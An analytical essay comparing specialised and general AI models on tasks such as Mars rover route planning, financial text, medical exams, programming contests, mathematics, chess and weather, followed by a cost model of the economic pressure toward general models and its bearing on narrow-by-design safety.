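NASA's Perseverance rover needs to drive autonomously because a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Its navigation software uses stereo cameras to map the ground ahead, compares possible paths and rejects any that might damage the rover. In its first Martian year, nearly two Earth years, the rover drove 17.7 km and used this software for 88% of the distance. It once covered almost 700 metres without human review.

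People on Earth still planned the rover's routes by studying images and marking waypoints, and the rover found its own way between them. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave this planning to Claude, a general model made by Anthropic. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then wrote the waypoints in the rover's command language.

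Engineers ran the plan through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared it with ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, and made small changes where the photographs showed sand on either side of a narrow passage. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Route planning resembles office work in some ways. The destination and terrain are different each time, and the planner has to combine several sources of information. The planning is also done on Earth, where people have time to correct mistakes. Nobody can step in during the drive itself, and the laboratory left that to software that can only drive and that can reject a dangerous path even if the plan includes it. Two short drives are too few to show how reliable Claude is as a planner, but this arrangement required very little trust in Claude.

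## Specialised and general models compared on the same tasks

Developers have built both specialised systems and general models that can do some of the same tasks. Comparing them can test whether breadth makes a model better or worse at a single task. If the specialised systems perform as well as the general models, building only narrow systems gives up little performance on those tasks.

Fair comparisons between specialised and general models are rare because the models usually differ in size, release date and computing budget, and the test questions may have been in one model's training data (leakage). Many "specialised" models are general models with extra training in one field, so they can do more than they are used for.

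### Why training on other data can help

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance on another. A model that has learned grammar from novels, for example, doesn't have to learn it again from medical notes.

A simple estimate shows when borrowed data helps. Suppose a new bakery wants to know how many loaves it will sell on an average day. Daily sales vary by about 10 loaves, so after *n* days the bakery's own average has a typical error of

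10 / √*n*

loaves. The owner could instead use the average for other bakeries in town, which differs from this bakery's true average by 2 loaves. After 4 days, the bakery's own figure is typically off by 5, so the borrowed one is better. After 25 days they are equally good, and after 100 days the bakery's own figure is off by only 1. A sensible mix of the two can beat both.

Broad training should help most when examples of the task are scarce, and less as they accumulate. Two earlier results fit this pattern. Recordings of robots are scarce, and adding web data nearly doubled RT-2's success in unfamiliar situations. Codex had plenty of public code to train on, so starting from a general model sped up its training but didn't improve its final score.

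Training on data from other subjects can also make a model worse at a task. Everything a model learns has to share a fixed number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and old associations can interfere with a new subject. When Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen taught a language model chess in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), they gave it new symbols for the pieces, partly because it had already learned other meanings of "bishop" and "knight".

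### Finance

In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50.6 billion parameters (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). About half of its training text was financial and the rest was general. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had no special financial training.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with BloombergGPT on public tests, using BloombergGPT's published scores. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. Most of the scores in the table are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. The last row shows accuracy.

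| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of comments about a particular company or topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying relationships in company filings | 47 | No score | 56 |
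| Answering linked questions that need arithmetic | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they share. This is weak evidence that breadth helps, because GPT-4 was probably much larger. Li and colleagues suggest size as an explanation. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the public test data during training.

The small models are a better test of specialisation because each learned from examples of the exact task. They beat GPT-4 on three tasks and nearly matched it on two. GPT-4 was clearly better only on the arithmetic questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

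However, the small models did well only when trained on text similar to the test material. The best method for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical technique much older than language models. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on a general collection of text. GPT-4 scored higher than 17 without any examples.

### Medical exams

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by further training PaLM 2, a general model, on medical questions. In 2023 it answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when its prompt included five worked examples.

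Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a separate training set, and the software discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.
2. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning.
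3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they had not fitted the prompt to the tests. GPT-4 did slightly better on these than on the rest. That check can't detect whether the questions were in GPT-4's original training data, though an earlier search had found no sign that it had memorised them.

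Medprompt contains no instructions specific to medicine, and it improved GPT-4's scores by a similar amount in fields such as law and accounting. It made specialised training unnecessary for this test, but it still relied on specialised data, in the form of a large collection of medical questions with known answers.

Size probably explains much of the change from earlier years. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), medical training was crucial when language models were small, but larger general models later outperformed the medical ones.

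Specialised models look better when they are compared with general models of the same size. Google's MedGemma is a version of its general Gemma 3 model with medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests, but beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that general models, after modest training on the local task, often matched or beat ready-made medical ones. A good starting model with some relevant training seems to work better than either alone.

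### Current tools for doctors

Two recent studies of medical AI products reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the later journal version. On exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

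Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers. The 620 questions were rewritten from ones physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

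The conditions of each study seemed to favour the winner. The open-ended conversations in the first study came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with written marking criteria, and GPT did best by those criteria. When Feng, Patel and colleagues had physicians directly compare answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came out ahead, by 14 points on accuracy.

The second study's main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent the surveys. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without accounts preferred OpenEvidence less strongly. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is little time to check a clinical answer.

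A reviewer also criticised the first study, writing that its first version contained "fundamental flaws" (peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, 2026). Spichak, reporting on the dispute, points to a lack of independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

Neither study shows which kind of tool is better, because the winner depended on the marking method. OpenEvidence is also a language model, so even a clear win would be weak evidence of what developers could achieve without language models.

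### Programming contests

In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how engineers built it from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. They trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

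For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. A selection procedure ran them on test inputs that the model had also written and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it had written many good programs that the selection procedure failed to pick.

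OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, o1's general successor. It scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 programs simply by which had taken the most computing to produce. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. For example, it would write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with that of a faster one.

The comparison favoured o3, which OpenAI trained for longer and on fresher data and tested after the olympiad, although a search for leaked problems found none. The fairest test of specialisation is to compare o1 before and after the engineers adapted it. The original o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a programming contest website that rates its users. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

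Specialising therefore helped a lot, but progress in general models soon made the specialised version obsolete. The engineering was still useful with other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download.

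### Mathematics

In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three of the other five.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its training by reinforcement learning on about 80 million problems. When it could not solve a problem, it trained further on variants of it until it found a proof. People had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants have nine hours in total.

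A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits, reading the problems and writing the proofs in English. OpenAI called its system a "general-purpose reasoning LLM" (announcement cited in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026).

The specialised and general systems were less different than these descriptions suggest. DeepMind had used its general Gemini model to translate AlphaProof's training problems into Lean, and had given the 2025 version of Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs and general advice about olympiad problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that ordinary versions of leading models failed to reach even bronze standard on the 2025 problems by themselves, but could reach gold with a procedure that repeatedly checked and revised their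 proofs.

The problems also differed between the years, and the general models had another year of development. Their clearest advantage was therefore the practical one of needing neither a human translator nor a separate system for geometry.

General models have since gone far beyond school contests. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

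In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a general model can contribute to work at the very top of a field, though it was not a head-to-head test and doesn't show what Claude could do alone. Confirming the proof also depended on a narrow program, Lean's checker, which cannot come up with a proof but can check every step of one that is far too long for a person to read. As with the Mars rover, a general model proposed a solution and narrow software could reject it.

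### Chess

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and general models still play far below that level. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the gap in October 2026. They connected a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, then trained the combination, QUEEN, to choose moves and explain them. They estimated ratings on the scale of Lichess, a chess website:

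| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. QUEEN should therefore score about 95% against Gemini, although it has only about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading general models.

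Most of QUEEN's skill came from the chess network, which has just 240 million parameters and plays at a nearly superhuman level without looking ahead through possible moves. When the researchers replaced this network with a written description of the board, the rating of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514. The chess network also plays better alone than QUEEN does, so adding the ability to explain moves reduced playing strength somewhat.

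General models were better at describing chess ideas. QUEEN's explanations scored 2.8 out of 5 for their use of concepts such as forks and pins, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 3.6. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own explanations. In the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5 rated its own medical answers far more highly than physicians did.

Newer general models have not closed the gap in playing strength. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rated Gemini 4 Carbon highest among them, at 2243, but after only 13 games and with a plausible range of 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867. These ratings are rough, since the same list rates GPT-5.6 Sol at only 1587, almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do.

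Chess skill doesn't reliably follow general ability. On the same list, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, is still ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 1,000 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The older model's training text probably contained many records of chess games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained on chess data, so the design of language models is not the main obstacle to playing well.

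Leakage is easier to rule out with new positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that its researchers generated and had not published elsewhere. In December 2025 the best general model solved fewer than 40% of them. The two best of five human players solved 75% of their samples. Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, supplied the answers treated as correct.

Engines such as Stockfish are stronger still, but their published ratings come from games against each other. For example, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829, but that rating is for a variant with shuffled starting positions and isn't on the same scale as a Lichess rating.

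### Protein structure and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. The related sequences help because positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures determined by experiment.

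In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a blind contest in predicting protein structures. The organisers knew the structures but had not published them, so they were very unlikely to be in its training data. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the method to DNA and small molecules. Chatbots can discuss a protein or run such a program, but they are not an established substitute for one.

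Weather forecasting has changed from one kind of specialised system to another. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the next six hours, then uses its own output to predict the six hours after that. It beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model every day alongside its conventional one.

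These results show that learned specialised models can beat older specialised models, but not that they beat general models, which hardly anyone uses to calculate a forecast. The learned models also start from an estimate of the current weather that conventional models help to produce.

Some breadth is useful even here. Microsoft trained Aurora (2025) on a large mixture of weather and climate data, then on much smaller datasets for air pollution and ocean waves. It matched or beat the usual air-pollution forecasts on most measures. This is transfer between related physical problems, and a model can benefit from it without learning unrelated skills such as writing.

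### Why some specialists keep their lead

Chess, protein structure and weather all come with plentiful data in a fixed format. A chess position always has 64 squares, a protein is a string of about 20 kinds of amino acid, and a weather model receives measurements on the same grid every time. Developers can also score each attempt precisely, by the result of a game or the distance between a prediction and a measurement. With this much data on its own task, a specialised model gains little from data on other tasks.

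Specialised systems can lose their advantage even on tasks with a clear score. Programming contests and Lean proofs have such scores, and general models have used them to improve through reinforcement learning. General models may compete better there than in chess because contest problems are stated in words and keep requiring new combinations of ideas, so knowledge from other areas remains useful. AI companies have also put much more effort into code and mathematics than into chess. If they trained their general models heavily on chess, the gap with specialised chess systems would probably shrink.

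When general models have beaten specialised ones, the general model was usually newer or larger, so these results are better evidence of how fast general models improve than of any benefit from breadth itself. The closer comparisons favour specialisation. Extra training made o1 better at programming contests, MedGemma beat larger models on medical images while losing little general ability, and small models trained for one financial task often beat GPT-4.

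These gains support narrow use more than narrow-by-design safety, because Med-PaLM 2, MedGemma and o1-ioi all began as general models and a ban on general models would have prevented them. Stockfish, AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast did not need a general model. The evidence that developers can do without general models is therefore strongest for tasks with structured data and much weaker for work that depends on language.

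## The economic pressure toward general models

Customers may choose a general model over a specialised system that does the job better, because somebody has to pay to build the specialised system. This pressure toward generality favours systems that can do more kinds of job. It is easy to confuse with pressure toward autonomy, which favours systems that need less human help. Metro operators faced only the pressure toward autonomy, because they wanted trains that ran without drivers but did not need them to do other jobs.

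### Why tools become agents

Karnofsky proposed AI that gives advice and leaves action to people. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more capable than such tools and would outcompete them in the market.

The market argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

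Here *h* is the share of the original time that a person takes, and *k* is how many times faster the machine has become. If a person takes half the original time, a machine that is ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. The owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the machine gets faster.

The person may also stop being useful as a check. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

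Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had recorded. Gwern also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice.

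The argument about ability has held up less well than the argument about markets. Language models learned mostly by prediction, much as AlphaGo did in its first stage. A program that picks its own training examples is also still far from one that can spend money or move a robot.

Both arguments give reasons to expect pressure toward autonomy, but almost none to expect pressure toward breadth. Go programs and share-trading software are narrow, and a robotaxi lets its passengers arrive without driving, which is what Gwern says they want. A system can also run without a person and still have automatic checks, such as the order limit that Knight Capital lacked.

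Companies do feel this pressure with general models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that AI laboratories build agents because their users want them. But that demand doesn't explain why the agents are general. The most likely reason is the cost of development.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an insurer wants software to sort incoming claims. A specialised system costs *F* to develop and *s* each time it sorts a claim. Adapting a general model costs *A*, and each use costs *g*. After *n* uses the totals are:

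specialist: *F* + *s* × *n*

general model: *A* + *g* × *n*

If the specialist costs more to develop but less to run, it becomes cheaper overall once

*n* > (*F* − *A*) / (*g* − *s*)

If a specialist model costs $2 million to develop and $0.001 per use, and a general model costs $50,000 to adapt and $0.02 per use, the specialist becomes cheaper overall after about 103 million uses ($1,950,000 / $0.019). An insurer with 10,000 claims a day would take 28 years to reach that threshold, while a payment network that checks 10 million transactions a day would take less than 11 days.

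*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) divides costs in the same way. In its model, fixed costs determine whether a firm should adopt an AI system, and costs per use determine how much work the firm gives to the system instead of to people.

General models have their biggest advantage when a firm has many different jobs. Suppose the insurer has 200 small jobs, each done 100,000 times a year. Building 200 specialists would cost $400 million. Adapting a general model to all 200 would cost $10 million, plus $400,000 a year to run it. The general model cost far more to develop than any specialist would, but its developer spreads that cost over a huge number of customers and recovers it through *g*.

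The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Uses after which the specialist is cheaper |
|---|---|
| No change | 103 million |
| The general model's price per use falls to $0.004 | 650 million |
| Adapting the general model costs $1 million | 53 million |
| The specialist makes fewer mistakes, which saves $0.05 per use | 28 million |
| Developers adapt a small general model into a specialist for $100,000 | 2.6 million |
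| Proving the general model safe costs $2 million more than proving the specialist safe | Cheaper from the first use |

Adaptation can easily cost more than $50,000. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant. Lawyers, other experts and engineers spent six months refining the model behind it on about 30,000 legal questions.

A specialist can also cost much less than $2 million. *MELABenchv1* (2025) compares small models trained for particular tasks in Maltese with larger models that only receive instructions. Training one of the small models took about as much computing as using it a million times. If a larger model needs 100 times as much computing per answer, the small model uses less computing in total, including training, after about 10,000 answers. This comparison excludes staff and collecting examples, which often make up most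 of the cost.

Factories face a similar calculation. A conventional production line makes each item cheaply but can take days or weeks to set up for a new product. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives the smallest batch worth making as the fixed and switching costs divided by the profit on each item. If switching costs $50,000, each item earns $10 in profit, and there are no other fixed costs, the smallest worthwhile batch is 5,000 items. A robot that cut the switching cost to $1,000 would reduce that to 100.

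### The cost of proving safety

Some buyers also have to show a regulator, an insurer or their own managers that a system is safe. If this costs *V*ₛ for the specialist and *V*g for the general model, the threshold becomes

(*F* + *V*ₛ − *A* − *V*g) / (*g* − *s*)

In the insurer's case, the specialist is cheaper from the first use if proving the general model safe costs at least $1.95 million more than proving the specialist safe. That is a modest sum by the standards of aviation or medicine.

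A general model usually costs more to test because it accepts more kinds of input and can respond in more ways. It may also change during testing. Stanford Medicine (2025) warns that a generative model can change daily, so the version in a clinical trial may no longer exist when the trial ends. A hospital can keep one version fixed if the supplier allows it, but then it gives up later improvements.

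Restricting how a general model is used can make it much cheaper to test. If the insurer's software can only attach one of 12 labels to a claim, testers can measure how often each label is wrong, whatever else the underlying model could do. An independent safety layer helps in the same way, as the Mars rover's navigation software did when Claude planned its route. Strict certification therefore favours systems with few possible actions, which may include a general model behind tight restrictions.

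### What the model predicts about prices

The cost model predicts that narrow systems will last where volume is very high or certification is strict. They should also last in controllers that must react within milliseconds, because a large model is too slow for that however little it costs. General models should take over the many small jobs that were too expensive to automate separately.

Falling prices should increase general models' share. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

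Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, describes a fast drop in OpenAI's prices. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6. The price of a request with 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens fell from 10 cents to 2 cents. In the insurer's example, that would raise the threshold from about 20 million uses to 103 million.

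Luna can only partly replace GPT-5.5. It scored higher on only 9 of the 23 tests that OpenAI reported for both models, although it did so on 7 of the 10 that covered agents and professional work. It scored 41% on a test of recall from long documents, against 82% for GPT-5.5. An insurer that only needs to sort short claims would lose little by switching to Luna.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. So *g* falls quickly for a job whose difficulty stays the same, but may rise for a firm that always uses the newest model.

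Cheaper computing lowers the specialist's running cost too, but it doesn't make the specialist competitive again. If *g* and *s* both fall by a factor of five, the gap between them also shrinks by a factor of five, and the specialist needs five times as many uses to repay its development cost, *F*. A fall in *F* is the main thing that could offset this. General models are probably lowering *F* already, since they can write a specialist's code and label its training examples.

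A specialised model also has to earn back its cost before a better general model comes out. Chip makers faced the same problem earlier. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) recounts how, for decades, the next generation of general-purpose processors could quickly overtake specialised hardware, so chip makers had little reason to risk building it. Once neural networks created enough demand, companies did build chips specifically for them, as the cost model would predict at high volume.

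### What firms use

Official surveys show that AI has spread quickly among European firms since general models became widely available. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. Between 2024 and 2025, the fastest-growing use was analysing written language, which rose 4.9 percentage points to 11.8% of firms (*One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, The Brussels Times). *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) offers an explanation that fits the cost model. Older machine learning required specialised skills and data for each prediction task, which limited its spread.

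Firms still use the older methods. In Ireland, 10.8% of firms used AI for data mining in 2025 and 9.3% used it to generate language, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence*. These surveys count firms that use AI at all, so they don't measure how much work each kind of system does. They also classify AI by task, so a firm that uses AI to analyse text could be using either a specialised program or a chatbot.

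For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots, and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, mostly from the leading laboratories, and 14 used models without any further training. The teams said running costs were negligible next to the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. Further training took a lot of work, and teams might have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

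The exceptions fit the cost model. One team trained its own model for infrastructure maintenance because the volume of requests made a commercial model too expensive. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had trained their models further. Four teams is a tiny sample, and the study covers only agents built on language models, so it provides no evidence about firms that chose a conventional narrow system.

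Pan and colleagues also found that firms were much keener on generality than on autonomy. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of work in advance, and many agents could read information but not change anything. The builders set these limits because they did not trust the agents to be reliable.

Demand for general models keeps growing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier. It also cites Microsoft's statement that more than 300 customers of its Foundry service were on track to use over a trillion tokens each. At 10,000 tokens per request, a trillion tokens is 100 million requests, close to the threshold in the insurer's example. Some of these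 customers could probably justify a specialist model, but only if most of their requests were for the same job.

### The case for small specialised models

Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia argue that companies are wasting money on large models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) observes that most requests inside an agent are for repetitive tasks, such as picking a tool, filling in a form or summarising a document in a fixed format. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can learn these tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

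The paper sets out how a company could make the switch:

1. Record the requests that the agent sends to its large model, along with the answers.
2. Remove private information, and keep 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group similar requests to find the recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task and train it on the examples, sometimes by distillation from the large model.
5. Send those requests to the small models, and retrain them as the work changes.

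Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests in three publicly available agents. If every request costs the same, moving 40% of them to a model that is 10 times cheaper cuts the bill by 36%, and moving 70% to one 30 times cheaper cuts it by 68%. The savings would probably be smaller in practice, since the easiest requests to move are likely to be short and cheap already. The percentages are also judgements based on what each agent does, and the researchers did not test them by replacing the large models and measuring the results.

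Other work supports the claim about ability. *Exstill* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to choose among more than 10,000 software tools and did better than a 402-billion-parameter model on a standard test. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), a 350-million-parameter model passed 77.55% of a set of tool-using tasks after further training, well ahead of larger models. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) extends the argument to energy use and proposes choosing models by their performance in one field relative to the energy and money they use.

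The case for small models is weakest on the economics of running many of them. A provider can keep one large model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialist model may sit idle for much of the day. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and say the answer depends on the case. They also accept that large models have a head start, with an estimated $57 billion already invested in the data centres that serve them. Much of that equipment could run small models too, so the investment favours large central providers more than general models.

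A company with enough volume can also run a general model itself, so high volume doesn't always lead to a specialist model. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for the largest open models at more than $200,000, and finds that much smaller ones perform nearly as well on many business tasks.

Usage data so far give the Nvidia researchers little support. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), partly produced by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that small open models were losing share there to medium and large ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), using data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models. However, OpenRouter cannot record models that companies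 run on their own computers, where specialised ones are most likely to be.

Sending each request to the best of several large models doesn't help much either. Kaliaperumal calculated that the best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score across 14 tests, so perfect selection among six models would add only 2.4 points. Most firms can reasonably decide that a second model isn't worth the trouble.

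### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that general models will spread quickly through work where mistakes do serious harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on their review of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked factors. None used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

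Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since complex models are hard to check before release. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The tool was narrow, so its failure is also a reason not to assume that *V*ₛ is small.

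They also argue that a general model is only one part of a product. Social media recommendation systems use increasingly general learning methods, but they can still need around a million lines of ordinary code. In the cost model, *A* may therefore stay high even as *g* falls. Organisations also take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

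The essay explains well why old narrow systems last, but it is weaker as a forecast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Adoption has also been fast in coding, where mistakes are easy to find and undo. Cautious regulators can keep general models out of cockpits for decades without slowing their spread through offices.

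### Whether a small model cut from a general one is narrow

Many of the specialist models in the Nvidia proposal would start as general models, so whether they count as narrow depends on what they can still do after specialized training.

Further training on one task mostly adds a skill and doesn't reliably remove others, so an 8-billion-parameter model that has learned to choose tools may still be able to hold a conversation or write code. Such a model is narrow in use but not in capability. A 350-million-parameter model is closer to being narrow because it never had much broad ability. Distillation can produce a narrow system if the student model starts untrained and learns only the task, but developers often start with a small general model because it needs fewer examples.

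A specialist that passes this test may still depend on a general model for training data, starting parameters or later updates. A ban on general models would raise the cost of developing the insurer's specialist from $100,000 back to $2 million.

### Addition and replacement

So far, economic pressure has mostly added general models alongside narrow systems. Feedback controllers, autopilots and train control systems meet all the conditions under which the cost model favours specialists, and no evidence suggests that general models are displacing them. General models are mainly used for work that people used to do by hand or that narrow software did badly. They are more likely to replace narrow systems in language work, where they quickly outperformed products such as BloombergGPT. Some narrow systems are also becoming less modular, as Waymo's did when it merged its modules into fewer, larger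 models.

This is good for the reliability of power stations and railways, whose operators have little reason to replace a tested controller with a general model. It does much less for narrow-by-design safety, because the number of narrow systems could keep rising for decades while general models become steadily more capable and more dangerous.

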